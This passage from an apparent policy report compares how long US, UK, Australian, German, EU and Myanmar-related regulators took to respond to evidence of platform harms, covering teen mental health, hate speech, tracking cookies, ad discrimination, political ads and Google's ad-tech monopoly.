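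Critics disagreed about what the settlement lacked. Florida did not join, and its attorney general called the payments "peanuts" (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, Associated Press). The complaint has some basis, since the guaranteed payments in the court documents come to about $1.17 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Before the trial, the states had sought as much as $1.4 trillion (Texas Public Radio, 2026). Béjar welcomed the deal but objected that it lets Meta define harm, and he compared a time limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day.

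Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy made a more basic criticism in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026). She argued that the agreement doesn't change the advertising business that rewards Meta for holding teenagers' attention, and that the protections depend on Meta correctly identifying who is a teenager. The second point is partly right. Within the first year, the agreement allows Meta's own age-detection methods to misclassify up to 14% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and the limits would not apply to those teenagers. For methods licensed from other companies, the ceiling is 10%. But Meta can't be the only judge of its own work, because the agreement requires accredited outside testers and an independent auditor.

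The judgment binds only Meta and gives private parties no right to sue over breaches. Thousands of cases brought by families and school districts continue.

Congress has still not set a rule for the whole industry. Senators first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, and a version passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024 but did not pass the House. In late June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 to 117. It left out the duty of care, a general obligation on platforms to prevent harm to young users, which senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Some senators called the package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's bill on 5 August, but the two chambers still had to settle their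 differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). By that date, this case had been open for more than 104 months, counting from the Twenge study.

### The United Kingdom

Concern in Britain began early. In May 2017 the Royal Society for Public Health, a charity, asked 1,479 people aged 14 to 24 how five platforms affected their health and well-being, and Instagram scored worst. On 11 October the government published a green paper, a consultation document on possible policy. It dealt largely with bullying, abuse and pornography, and leaned towards a voluntary code and an industry levy.

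The death of Molly Russell triggered the government's response. She was 14 when she took her own life in November 2017, after viewing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm. Her father spoke publicly about her death in January 2019, and in April the government proposed a legal duty of care. A coroner later found that online material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". The finding concerns only one child, but it doesn't depend on the disputed estimates of social media's average effect on teenagers.

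A draft bill followed in May 2021. Ministers and MPs then argued for two years, through two changes of prime minister, over how far the law should restrict legal content for adults. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, still had to write the detailed codes, and the child-safety duties did not apply until 25 July 2025. Services that children are likely to use must keep them away from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

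The Act passed 77 months after the charity's survey, and its duties took effect 98 months after the survey. Six years passed between the green paper and the Act, and the codes took another 21 months. This process produced a law for the whole industry, which the American lawsuits could not. But the Act is mainly about harmful content and sets no daily limit, so it largely doesn't address the complaint about compulsive use. Ofcom's early fines over age checks, such as £1 million against the pornography company AVS Group in December 2025, didn't involve the big social networks.

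### Australia's age limit

Australia legislated much faster. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for a minimum age on 10 September 2024. The government introduced its bill on 21 November and gave the public about a day to make submissions. Parliament passed the bill by 29 November. The law received royal assent on 10 December 2024, and the age limit applied from 10 December 2025. Major platforms must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that systematically fail to do so face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

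The early results are weak. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reported that most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often as before, and that their parents knew less about what they were doing. The regulator blamed poor age checks.

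An independent study led by the University of Newcastle, in Australia, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the ban until three months after it began. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Some used fake accounts or the accounts of friends and family. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the ban doesn't cover. This difference may mean the ban had a small effect, but the sample is too small to be confident.

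Both studies cover only the first three months, and neither result measures mental health. Children who already had accounts may also be the group whose behaviour is hardest to change, and a 10-year-old who never opens an account won't be counted as a success for years. Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teenage accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, though a blocked teenager can open another account.

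Enforcement has been slower than legislation. The regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in March, and those investigations were still open at the end of July. The government had meanwhile announced plans to double the maximum fine. By June 2026, Britain, France and several other countries were moving towards age limits similar to Australia's, although Australia had not yet shown that its limit worked.

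### The lag from each evidence date

The table shows the number of months from each candidate evidence date to each binding response. Where only the month of the evidence is certain, the count is from that month to the month of the response.

| Evidence date | US: Meta judgment, 26 Aug 2026 | UK: Act, 26 Oct 2023 | UK: duties apply, 25 July 2025 | Australia: Act, 10 Dec 2024 | Australia: age limit applies, 10 Dec 2025 |
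|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenge study, 14 Nov 2017 | 105 | 71 | 92 | 85 | 97 |
| Meta's internal presentation, Mar 2020 (private) | 77 | 43 | 64 | 57 | 69 |
| Press reports of the leak, 14 Sept 2021 | 59 | 25 | 46 | 39 | 51 |
| Braghieri study, Nov 2022 | 45 | 11 | 32 | 25 | 37 |
| Surgeon General's advisory, 23 May 2023 | 39 | 5 | 26 | 19 | 31 |

The British government had published its draft bill before the leak, so the 5 months in the bottom row don't mean that Parliament reacted quickly to an American advisory. The British and Australian figures also mix jurisdictions, because the evidence in the table comes from the United States.

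For the United States, 59 months is the most useful figure, because the leak led fairly directly to the investigation and then to the lawsuits. Recognition took 2 of those months and the decision took 57. If the 2017 survey evidence is accepted, the country took almost nine years. On the National Academies' view, all three countries arguably acted before there was enough evidence.

### The cost of secrecy

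Eighteen months passed between Meta's March 2020 presentation and the press reports. If the attorneys general would have opened an investigation as quickly in 2020 as they did after those reports, secrecy delayed the American response by about 18 months. That delay was substantial, but much shorter than the 57 months they then needed to obtain a binding order. Secrecy probably made little difference in Britain, because the government had already proposed a duty of care in 2019.

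Project Mercury stayed private for longer, at least 58 months between 2020 and November 2025. The effect of that secrecy on the lag is harder to estimate, because the states had sued two years before the public learned of the project, and similar research on adults was already in print. Publication might still have mattered, because a company can dismiss an outside study more easily than its own.

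Secrecy also gave the states a better case. A claim that Instagram caused a rise in depression would have depended on a question researchers dispute, whereas a deception claim depends largely on whether Meta's public statements matched what its staff had found. The internal documents were therefore valuable even where their science was poor. The Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) summarized the states' case as being that Meta had documented the harms internally and failed to warn parents.

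The states could obtain such documents through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. Discovery doesn't depend on a whistleblower, but it is slow. Plaintiffs generally have to defeat early attempts to dismiss the case, and companies can often keep these records confidential until someone files them in court and a judge unseals them. Mercury became public 25 months after the states sued.

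Discovery also creates a bad incentive, because a company that never studies its users has no damaging research to hand over. Haugen's documents and Mercury exist because Meta employed people to study these questions. The settlement addresses part of this problem, but only at Meta, which must now give the independent auditor yearly data on how well it detects teenagers' duplicate accounts, and figures on whether the compulsory pauses work.

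## Social media, hate speech and incitement to violence

Secrecy explains little of regulators' delay in responding to hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar. In 2017 the country's army drove some 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, from their homes. For nearly four years before that, people had been telling Facebook that hatred of Muslims was spreading on its platform, several of them in person at its California headquarters. No government has adopted a binding platform rule in response to the events in Myanmar. Australia, by contrast, passed a law 20 days after a gunman streamed a massacre on Facebook.

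### Myanmar

In 2012, about 1% of Myanmar's people used the internet. The government opened the phone market to competition the next year, the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2, and operators let customers use Facebook without data charges. According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), Facebook had 18 million active users there by 2018, many of whom used nothing else online.

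Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker studying online hate speech, met Facebook's head of communications and public policy, Elliot Schrage, in November 2013. Schrage put her in touch with the company's "compassion team", which worked mainly on bullying, according to the Myanmar Internet Project, an account by local campaigners. The researcher Matt Schissler briefed staff repeatedly in 2014 and gave a talk at headquarters in March 2015. David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, gave another that May. Facebook had little capacity to check what they described, because it had only one reviewer who spoke Burmese in 2014 and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million users there.

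Myanmar's government had some leverage over Facebook. In July 2014, after false rumours on Facebook and elsewhere set off deadly riots in Mandalay, it briefly blocked the site, and the company later agreed to consider removing pages that officials reported. But the state later committed the violence of 2017, and a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded in August 2018 that the authorities had condoned and echoed hate speech. The victims' government was therefore never likely to demand better moderation on their behalf. The cybersecurity law that the military issued in 2025 puts duties on large platforms, but critics see it as a way to control the army's opponents.

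Official recognition came in March 2018, when the chair of the UN mission said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, Time reported. That was 52 months after Callan's meeting and 7 months after the worst of the violence began. The mission's more cautious August report described Facebook's response as "slow and ineffective" but called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to actual violence. The army might have done the same without Facebook, so the evidence that the company hosted incitement is much stronger than the evidence that hosting it changed what happened.

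The mission could only make recommendations, and the changes that followed were voluntary. Facebook banned several senior officers on the day the mission's report came out (Jamieson and Whittaker, 2018, *U.N. blasts Facebook for being 'slow' to act on Rohingya 'genocide'*). In November it published an assessment it had commissioned from the non-profit BSR. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf that it had not been "doing enough" before 2018.

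By then Facebook had 99 new reviewers who spoke the country's languages. It was finding 63% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it, up from 13% a year earlier. That was progress, but the percentage leaves out posts that nobody found. In August 2018 Reuters had counted more than 1,000 abusive posts still online, some of them six years old. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports another 232 found during a year of monitoring.

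### Why the United States did not act

The US government had the most power over Facebook, but US law restricts what it can do. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, an online service does not count as the publisher of what its users post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues even after someone has told the company about a harmful post. Under a law the European Union adopted in 2000, a company that hosts illegal content keeps its immunity only if it acts quickly once it knows about the content. Warnings like Callan's can therefore create a legal risk in Europe if they identify particular illegal posts, but they generally don't in the United States.

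American courts have applied Section 230 to recommendations too. In February 2025 the same appeals court rejected a lawsuit that blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalising the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. The states that sued Meta over teenagers' mental health largely avoided this problem by challenging the product's design and the company's own statements. Complaints about hate speech, however, usually concern users' posts, which the statute covers.

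Congress could repeal Section 230 with an ordinary law, but the First Amendment would still apply. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government has been able to punish advocacy of violence only where the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Much of the racist abuse that is a crime in Germany is legal in the United States, so a duty to remove illegal posts would not cover it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court added that a platform's choice of what to show in its feed can itself be protected speech. Calling the United States slow here is a little misleading, because its constitution rules out the German response for most hate speech.

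### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany tried a voluntary approach first. In September 2015, as large numbers of refugees arrived and racist posts multiplied, the justice minister, Heiko Maas, set up a task force with Facebook, Google and Twitter. In December the companies promised to review most reported posts within 24 hours. In early 2017 the youth-protection body jugendschutz.net tested that promise by reporting illegal posts as an ordinary user would. YouTube deleted 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%.

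Maas presented a bill on the day the figures came out, 14 March 2017, and parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act on 30 June. From 1 January 2018, large networks had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. Companies that systemically failed to comply could be fined up to €50 million, according to the Counter Extremism Project (2019). Ritzmann's *Fighting Hate Speech and Terrorist Propaganda on Social Media in Germany* points out that the law created no new categories of illegal content. This helped it pass quickly, because the criminal code already defined what was forbidden and legislators only had to agree on a procedure.

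Critics expected companies to remove too much, since they risked a fine for leaving an illegal post up but not for deleting a legal one. Within days Twitter had blocked the satirical magazine *Titanic* for parodying a far-right politician. A lawyer quoted by Digiday said the larger platforms had started blocking content because of the law. Parliament did not give users a right to contest removals until 2021.

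Nobody knows how common wrongful removals were. Facebook's first report under the law, for the first half of 2018, listed complaints about 1,704 posts, of which the company deleted 362, or 21%. That rate doesn't show whether Facebook deleted posts too readily, because the company checked reported posts against its own rules first and left whatever it deleted at that stage out of the count. The University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* notes that the government's own evaluation in September 2020 lacked the data to judge the quality of the companies' decisions. *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, an analysis of the first company reports, found that the law might have sped up removals but that the reports contained too little information to be sure.

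The evidence on hate itself is better. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared places with more and less exposure to far-right social media, before and after the law. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for each standard deviation of extra exposure. An earlier version by Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2023) estimated that the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees fell by 4%. Both effects are small. The crime estimate also assumes that, without the law, hate crimes would have followed the same trend in more and less exposed places. This is uncertain because such crimes were already falling across Germany from their 2016 peak. Still, few laws on online speech have any evidence of an effect offline.

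The law's design may partly explain its small effect. *New school speech regulation as a regulatory strategy against hate speech* criticizes the Act for leaving recommendation algorithms alone and relying on users to complain. Members of a group that shares racist posts are unlikely to report one another.

### Australia after Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 an Australian gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Australia's government introduced a bill on 3 April, and parliament passed it on 4 April, according to Tech Against Terrorism (2021). It took effect on 6 April.

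Australia's law on abhorrent violent material covers recordings of terrorism, murder, torture, rape and kidnapping made by the perpetrators or their accomplices. Platforms must remove this material "expeditiously". According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Abhorrent Violent Material Act Fact Sheet*, they must also tell the federal police about material that shows violence in Australia. Fines can reach 10% of a company's annual turnover.

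Australia's law came 20 days after the Christchurch attack, but the first evidence of the problem came earlier. In April 2017 a man in Cleveland posted a video on Facebook of himself committing a murder, and measured from that case the lag was 24 months. New Zealand acted faster than Australia. Its chief censor used a 1993 law to ban the Christchurch video within days, which made sharing it a crime. That ban covered only one recording, while the Australian law applies to future ones.

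The Law Council of Australia criticised how quickly Parliament passed the law and warned that it could apply to whistleblowers who publish evidence of atrocities. Parliament held no committee inquiry before the vote. A committee did not agree to examine whether the law worked and whether its obligations were appropriate until 9 September 2021, 29 months after the vote.

There is little evidence of the law's effect. Officials from eSafety, the online safety regulator, said that platforms had generally complied and that the major ones responded fairly quickly, according to ZDNet's *eSafety thinks online platforms have done well in removing abhorrent violent content*. But the major platforms were already trying to remove the Christchurch video before the law existed, and there is no comparison of removal times before and after. In March 2025, eSafety (2025) still reported shortfalls in how large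 companies detected and removed terrorist and violent extremist material. A duty to remove a recording also can't prevent the first broadcast. By Facebook's account, the first user report of the Christchurch stream arrived 12 minutes after it had ended.

### The European Union's two laws

The European Commission, the EU's executive, began discussing terrorist propaganda with technology companies in a voluntary forum in December 2015. It proposed a binding regulation in September 2018, before the Christchurch attack. The regulation, adopted in April 2021, requires a platform to take down terrorist content within one hour of an order from a national authority. It began to apply on 7 June 2022, more than three years after the attack. France tried to go faster with a national law in May 2020, but its constitutional court struck down the main removal duties five weeks later because they would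 have encouraged companies to delete lawful posts.

The Commission agreed a voluntary code on hate speech with the main platforms in May 2016. It proposed a binding and much broader successor, the Digital Services Act (DSA), in December 2020. The DSA requires all platforms to handle reports of illegal content properly and to explain removals. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create, including those from recommendation algorithms, which the German law had not covered. The DSA bound the first very large platforms from August 2023, applied fully from 17 February 2024, and replaced most of the German Act that year.

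The table counts the months from each starting date to the adoption of a law and to the day its duties applied in full.

| Case | Clock starts | Months to adoption | Months to duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Cleveland video, 16 Apr 2017 | 24 | 24 |
| Australia | Christchurch attack, 15 Mar 2019 | under 1 (20 days) | under 1 (22 days) |
| Germany | Task force, Sept 2015 | 21 | 28 |
| Germany | Published removal test, 14 Mar 2017 | 4 | 10 |
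| EU, terrorist content | Voluntary forum, 3 Dec 2015 | 65 | 78 |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Voluntary code, 31 May 2016 | 77 | 93 |
| Myanmar | Callan's meeting, Nov 2013 (private) | open, over 156 | open |
| Myanmar | UN mission's statement, Mar 2018 | open, over 104 | open |

The lags in the EU rows, and in the German row that begins with the task force, are minimums because they are counted from official steps. Australia's law was the quickest and is also the narrowest. It banned a kind of recording that almost nobody defends, whereas the DSA had to settle the duties of every online platform in 27 countries.

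### Fines and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Commission opened its first formal case, against X (formerly Twitter), on 18 December 2023. The case covered risk management, content moderation, advertising and deceptive design, according to Pingen's *First Formal Proceedings Launched by Commission under DSA*. Nearly two years later, on 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The fine was for X's misleading blue checkmarks, its poor archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to data, not for hate speech.

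Similarly, Germany's first major fine under its own law, €2 million against Facebook in July 2019, was for under-reporting complaints, not for leaving illegal posts online. Regulators can prove a gap in a company's records more easily than a systematic failure to judge posts correctly, so they may impose a first sanction well before they test the duty people care about, which is removing illegal posts.

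The European Commission's list of its actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows two more fines, both for shopping sites: €200 million for Temu in May and €550 million for AliExpress in July. The Commission also accepted X's action plan in July, but the list shows no decision on how X handles illegal posts, almost three years after the case opened. Enforcement in 2026 has emphasized children's safety, risk assessments and addictive design, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

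Shortly before the first fine, the DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) attributed slow enforcement to the law's complexity and to geopolitics. The role of geopolitics has since become more visible. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* reported that X, its parent company and Elon Musk filed three court challenges to the fine on 16 February 2026. One includes the claim that the Commission ignored the novelty of the alleged offence when it set the amount, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026).

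In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court, accusing the Commission of "regulatory overreach" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission said it would defend the fine.

In January 2026 the Commission opened a second investigation of X, covering its recommendation system and Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, which users had prompted to make sexualised images of children. The investigation was still pending in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that if the Commission can't secure consequences for content so plainly illegal, it has little chance with more contested material. Much hate speech is contested because whether a post is illegal often depends on its context and on which member state's law applies.

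## Online advertising: tracking, discrimination, political messages and market power

Newspapers were warning about advertising cookies in 1996. The European Union adopted its first rule on cookies six and a half years later, and the United States still has no general federal rule on tracking. Three later complaints, about discrimination, political advertisements and Google's market power, also had mixed results. US officials eventually used a 1968 law to change how Facebook distributes housing advertisements. In the case on Google's market power, a US judge did not decide until September 2026 how the company must change a business built on a purchase that regulators had cleared in 2007.

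### Tracking

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and that the browser sends back on later visits. Shops use cookies to remember what is in a basket. A third-party cookie belongs to another company with content on the page, usually an advertising network. When someone opens a news article, the browser requests the advertisement from the network's server and sends the network's cookie with the request, generally along with the address of the page. If the network also has advertisements on a health site and a job site, it can recognise the same browser on all three and compile a history of what the person reads there, even without knowing their name.

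The Financial Times described cookies to a general audience on 12 February 1996, and the San Jose Mercury News did so the next day. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, were already working on a standard for cookies, which appeared as RFC 2109 in February 1997. Lou Montulli, who had invented the cookie at the browser company Netscape, was one of its two authors. Under the standard, browsers were not to send or accept most third-party cookies unless the user had switched them on.

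Twelve months after the first press reports, the engineers had published a technical fix. But the standard was voluntary, advertising networks objected to it, and Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on in their browsers. The engineers repeated the advice in 2000 and gave up in 2011, when a new standard left the choice to browser makers. Apple's Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default in 2020. That year Google promised to remove them from Chrome, the most popular browser, within two years, but in 2025 it confirmed that they would stay.

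European law addressed cookies before most browsers did. The ePrivacy Directive, adopted on 12 July 2002, required websites to tell users about cookies and let them refuse. An amendment of 25 November 2009 required consent in advance, except for cookies that a service strictly needs. EU directives work through national laws, which member states had to pass by October 2003 for the original and May 2011 for the amendment.

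Enforcement came much later. Spain's data protection authority issued what was probably the first fine under the consent rule in January 2014, a total of €3,500 against two jewellery companies. The French authority issued the first very large fine, €100 million against Google, in December 2020, almost 25 years after the Financial Times article.

Meanwhile, websites were asking for consent in ways that made refusal difficult. Midas Nouwens and colleagues found in a 2020 study of 680 British sites that only 11.8% met a minimal reading of the law, with no pre-ticked boxes and refusal as easy as acceptance. In a separate experiment, removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A consent rule can therefore lead many people to agree to tracking without showing whether they want it.

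### Advertising auctions and Meta's legal basis

Advertising auctions spread personal data to more companies than a single network's cookie does. While a page loads, the site's software sends a "bid request" to an exchange. The request can include the page address, an identifier for the browser, details of the device and an approximate location. The exchange forwards it to many potential buyers, which have about a tenth of a second to bid. Only the winner shows an advertisement, but no technical barrier stops the other recipients from keeping the data. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns against these auctions, estimated in 2022 that the auctions broadcast the average European's data 376 times a day and the average American's 747 times.

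Johnny Ryan of the browser company Brave and two British campaigners complained to the Irish and British regulators on 12 September 2018. The British regulator reported in June 2019 that much of the industry's processing looked unlawful, then suspended its work during the pandemic. Ireland opened an inquiry into Google's ad auctions in May 2019 and had published no decision six years later. Belgium's regulator fined IAB Europe, the trade body behind the standard consent pop-up, €250,000 in February 2022. A Brussels court upheld the fine in May 2025 but narrowed the trade body's responsibility for the auctions.

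The privacy group noyb filed the complaints about Meta on 25 May 2018, the day the EU's general privacy law began to apply. They concerned Meta's legal basis for using personal data. Meta had just stopped relying on consent for personalised advertising and argued instead that the advertising was part of its contract with users. If that was right, people who wanted to use Facebook had no right to refuse personalised advertising.

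Ireland's regulator, which oversees Meta because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, initially accepted the argument. Other European regulators objected and overruled it through their joint board. On 4 January 2023, 55 months after the complaints, the Irish regulator announced fines of €390 million and gave Meta three months to comply.

Meta then continued its behavioural advertising on another ground, its "legitimate interests". The EU's highest court largely rejected that ground in July 2023, and that autumn regulators banned Meta from using either ground for behavioural advertising. Meta kept the advertising going by offering users a choice between accepting personalised advertisements and paying a monthly fee. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for that offer under a newer competition law, the Digital Markets Act, and in December Meta committed to offering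 a version with less personalised advertisements.

The EU has also struggled to update the cookie rules. The Commission proposed a replacement for the ePrivacy Directive in January 2017 and announced its withdrawal in February 2025. That November, it proposed exempting some low-risk uses, such as counting a site's own visitors, and requiring sites to offer one-click refusal and respect it for six months. Browsers would eventually send users' preferences automatically, though media companies could ignore the signal. The proposal partly returns, nearly 29 years later, to the 1997 idea that cookie choices should be handled in the browser.

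### Discrimination in who sees an advertisement

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, released the first systematic study on 28 January 2013. She searched Google and Reuters' website for 2,184 full names whose first names were given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. Many searches brought up advertisements from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. On the Reuters site, 60% of its advertisements next to Black-identifying names mentioned an arrest, compared with 48% next to white-identifying names. The wording did not depend on whether anyone with that name had an arrest record.

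Sweeney could not tell who was responsible. Instant Checkmate said it had supplied the same ad texts for both groups. Google's software learns which version attracts more clicks, so searchers' prejudices could have produced the pattern without either company intending it. That possibility makes discrimination law hard to apply. The study led to no binding rule on how Google matches ads to names.

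ProPublica's test of Facebook was easier to act on. On 28 October 2016, the news organisation reported buying an advertisement that targeted people looking for housing and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans housing advertisements that express a racial preference, so lawyers recognised the problem immediately.

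Facebook promised to fix the problem after ProPublica's first report on discriminatory advertising. In November 2017 ProPublica tested it again by submitting dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as Jews, African Americans and Spanish speakers, and Facebook approved every one. The first binding response came in July 2018, 21 months after the first report, when Washington State's attorney general obtained an agreement from Facebook to remove the exclusion options. A settlement with civil rights groups in March 2019 also stopped housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting people by age, sex or postcode.

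These agreements changed what advertisers could request, but not Facebook's delivery algorithm, which decides who within the chosen audience sees an advertisement. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues published a test of that algorithm on 3 April 2019. They bought sets of advertisements with the same audience, budget and timing, and varied only the content. Facebook doesn't report the race of viewers, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences in which a viewer's location indicated race.

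On Facebook, advertisements for timber industry jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and for taxi jobs it was about 75% Black. In another test, the researchers made the pictures almost transparent, so that software could see them but people could not. Delivery was still skewed, which suggests that Facebook's software was predicting who would be interested before users had reacted.

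Six days before the study appeared, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had charged Facebook with housing discrimination in both ad targeting and ad delivery. The Justice Department took over the case and settled it in June 2022. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a system to reduce the skew in ad delivery. The system began operating for housing ads in January 2023.

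The settlement limits the gap between a group's share of the people eligible to see an advertisement and its share of the views. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 65% of the views, the gap is 15 points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the gap by sex within 10 points for 91.7% of the covered advertisements, and the gap by estimated race within 10 points for 81%.

Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside and reported in 2025 that it reduced the gap in delivery but raised the price of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement counts views instead of individuals, so Meta can satisfy it by showing an advertisement less often to the favoured group, and a Black house-hunter may see no more listings than before. Still, this is one of the few cases in which an American regulator required a platform to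 change its algorithm to meet a numerical target.

### Political advertisements

On 6 September 2017, Facebook disclosed that accounts probably run from Russia had spent about $100,000 on some 3,000 advertisements between June 2015 and May 2017. It later estimated that 10 million people had seen them, and that unpaid posts from the same operation might have reached 126 million. Most of the advertisements dealt with divisive subjects such as race, guns and immigration, and didn't mention the election or a candidate. The disclosure is good evidence of foreign interference, but there is little evidence that the interference affected votes.

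Three senators introduced the Honest Ads Act on 19 October 2017, six weeks after the disclosure. It would require large platforms to keep a public file of political advertisements from anyone spending more than $500 and to make reasonable efforts to keep foreigners from buying them. The House passed its main provisions in 2019 and 2021 as part of larger election bills, but those bills failed in the Senate and Congress has never enacted the Act.

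The Federal Election Commission already had authority over part of the problem. In October 2011, well before the Russian purchases, it asked for comments on disclaimers for internet advertisements, but it did not finish the rule until 1 December 2022. Paid online political advertisements now generally have to name their sponsor, as television ones do. But the rule mostly covers messages that support or oppose candidates or ask for donations, so it would have missed many of the Russian advertisements.

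Facebook and Google filled some of the gap in 2018 with identity checks for political advertisers and searchable public archives. Victor Le Pochat and colleagues examined 33.8 million Facebook advertisements to see how well the company detected political advertisements that advertisers had not declared. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more of these than it caught. In the United States, 55% of the advertisements it flagged were not political.

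The EU also began with a voluntary code, which Facebook, Google and Twitter signed in October 2018. The EU adopted a binding regulation on 13 March 2024, and most of the rules applied from 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must state who paid and how much, and advertisers need a person's explicit consent before using their data for targeting. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertisements in the three months before a vote.

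Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU before the deadline instead of complying. Google announced its decision in November 2024, and Meta, which called the requirements unworkable, followed in July 2025. This ended foreign-funded advertisements on their services, but also lawful ones from local candidates, including newcomers without a large following. Unpaid posts, which accounted for most of the Russian operation's reach, continue. The European lag has a clear end date, but the two largest services dropped the political advertisements that legislators had meant to make transparent.

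### Google's advertising technology

A website that sells advertising space manages that space with a publisher ad server. The server offers the space to one or more exchanges, where buying tools bid on behalf of advertisers. Google owns a leading product at each stage: the ad server DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), the exchange AdX and the buying tool Google Ads. It therefore represents the seller and many of the buyers, and also runs the auction.

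Google obtained DFP by buying DoubleClick, in a deal the FTC valued at $3.1 billion. In 2007 the privacy group EPIC and two others urged the agency to halt the deal, although their main concern was personal data. The review took nearly eight months, and according to the FTC's *Statement of Federal Trade Commission Concerning Google/DoubleClick*, staff held over 100 interviews and examined more than 2 million pages of documents. On 20 December 2007 the commissioners voted four to one to close the review. The FTC said it "intends to act quickly" if Google later engaged in unlawful tying, which means making customers take one product in order to get another.

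The dissenter, Pamela Jones Harbour, argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* that merger law is "inherently forward-looking", and her predictions about the market differed from the majority's. The European Commission also cleared Google's purchase of DoubleClick without conditions, on 11 March 2008 (Brannon, 2008, *Competitor Complaints About Google/DoubleClick Rejected*).

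Texas and nine other states sued Google over these tools in December 2020. The Justice Department and several other states filed the first federal lawsuit in January 2023, 15 years and one month after the promise to act quickly, which a different agency had made. The Justice Department alleged that Google had subverted competition for over 15 years.

Counting from the merger's clearance may be unfair, because a merger that could lead to abuse is not yet an abuse. PPC Land reports that the European Commission dated Google's violation from 2014. Publishers began using header bidding that same year, a technique that offers advertising space to several exchanges before Google's. *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes two of the practices that weakened header bidding. "Last Look" let Google see the best rival bid and beat it by a penny. A later pricing rule stopped publishers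 from setting a higher minimum price for Google's exchange than for others. Outsiders would have had trouble documenting either practice in its first years, because the auctions take place inside Google's systems.

Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled on 17 April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. She also found that it had illegally tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX, but she rejected the claim about advertisers' tools. The government then asked her to make Google sell AdX and, potentially, parts of DFP. It argued that Google could otherwise manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business but spares it* (2026).

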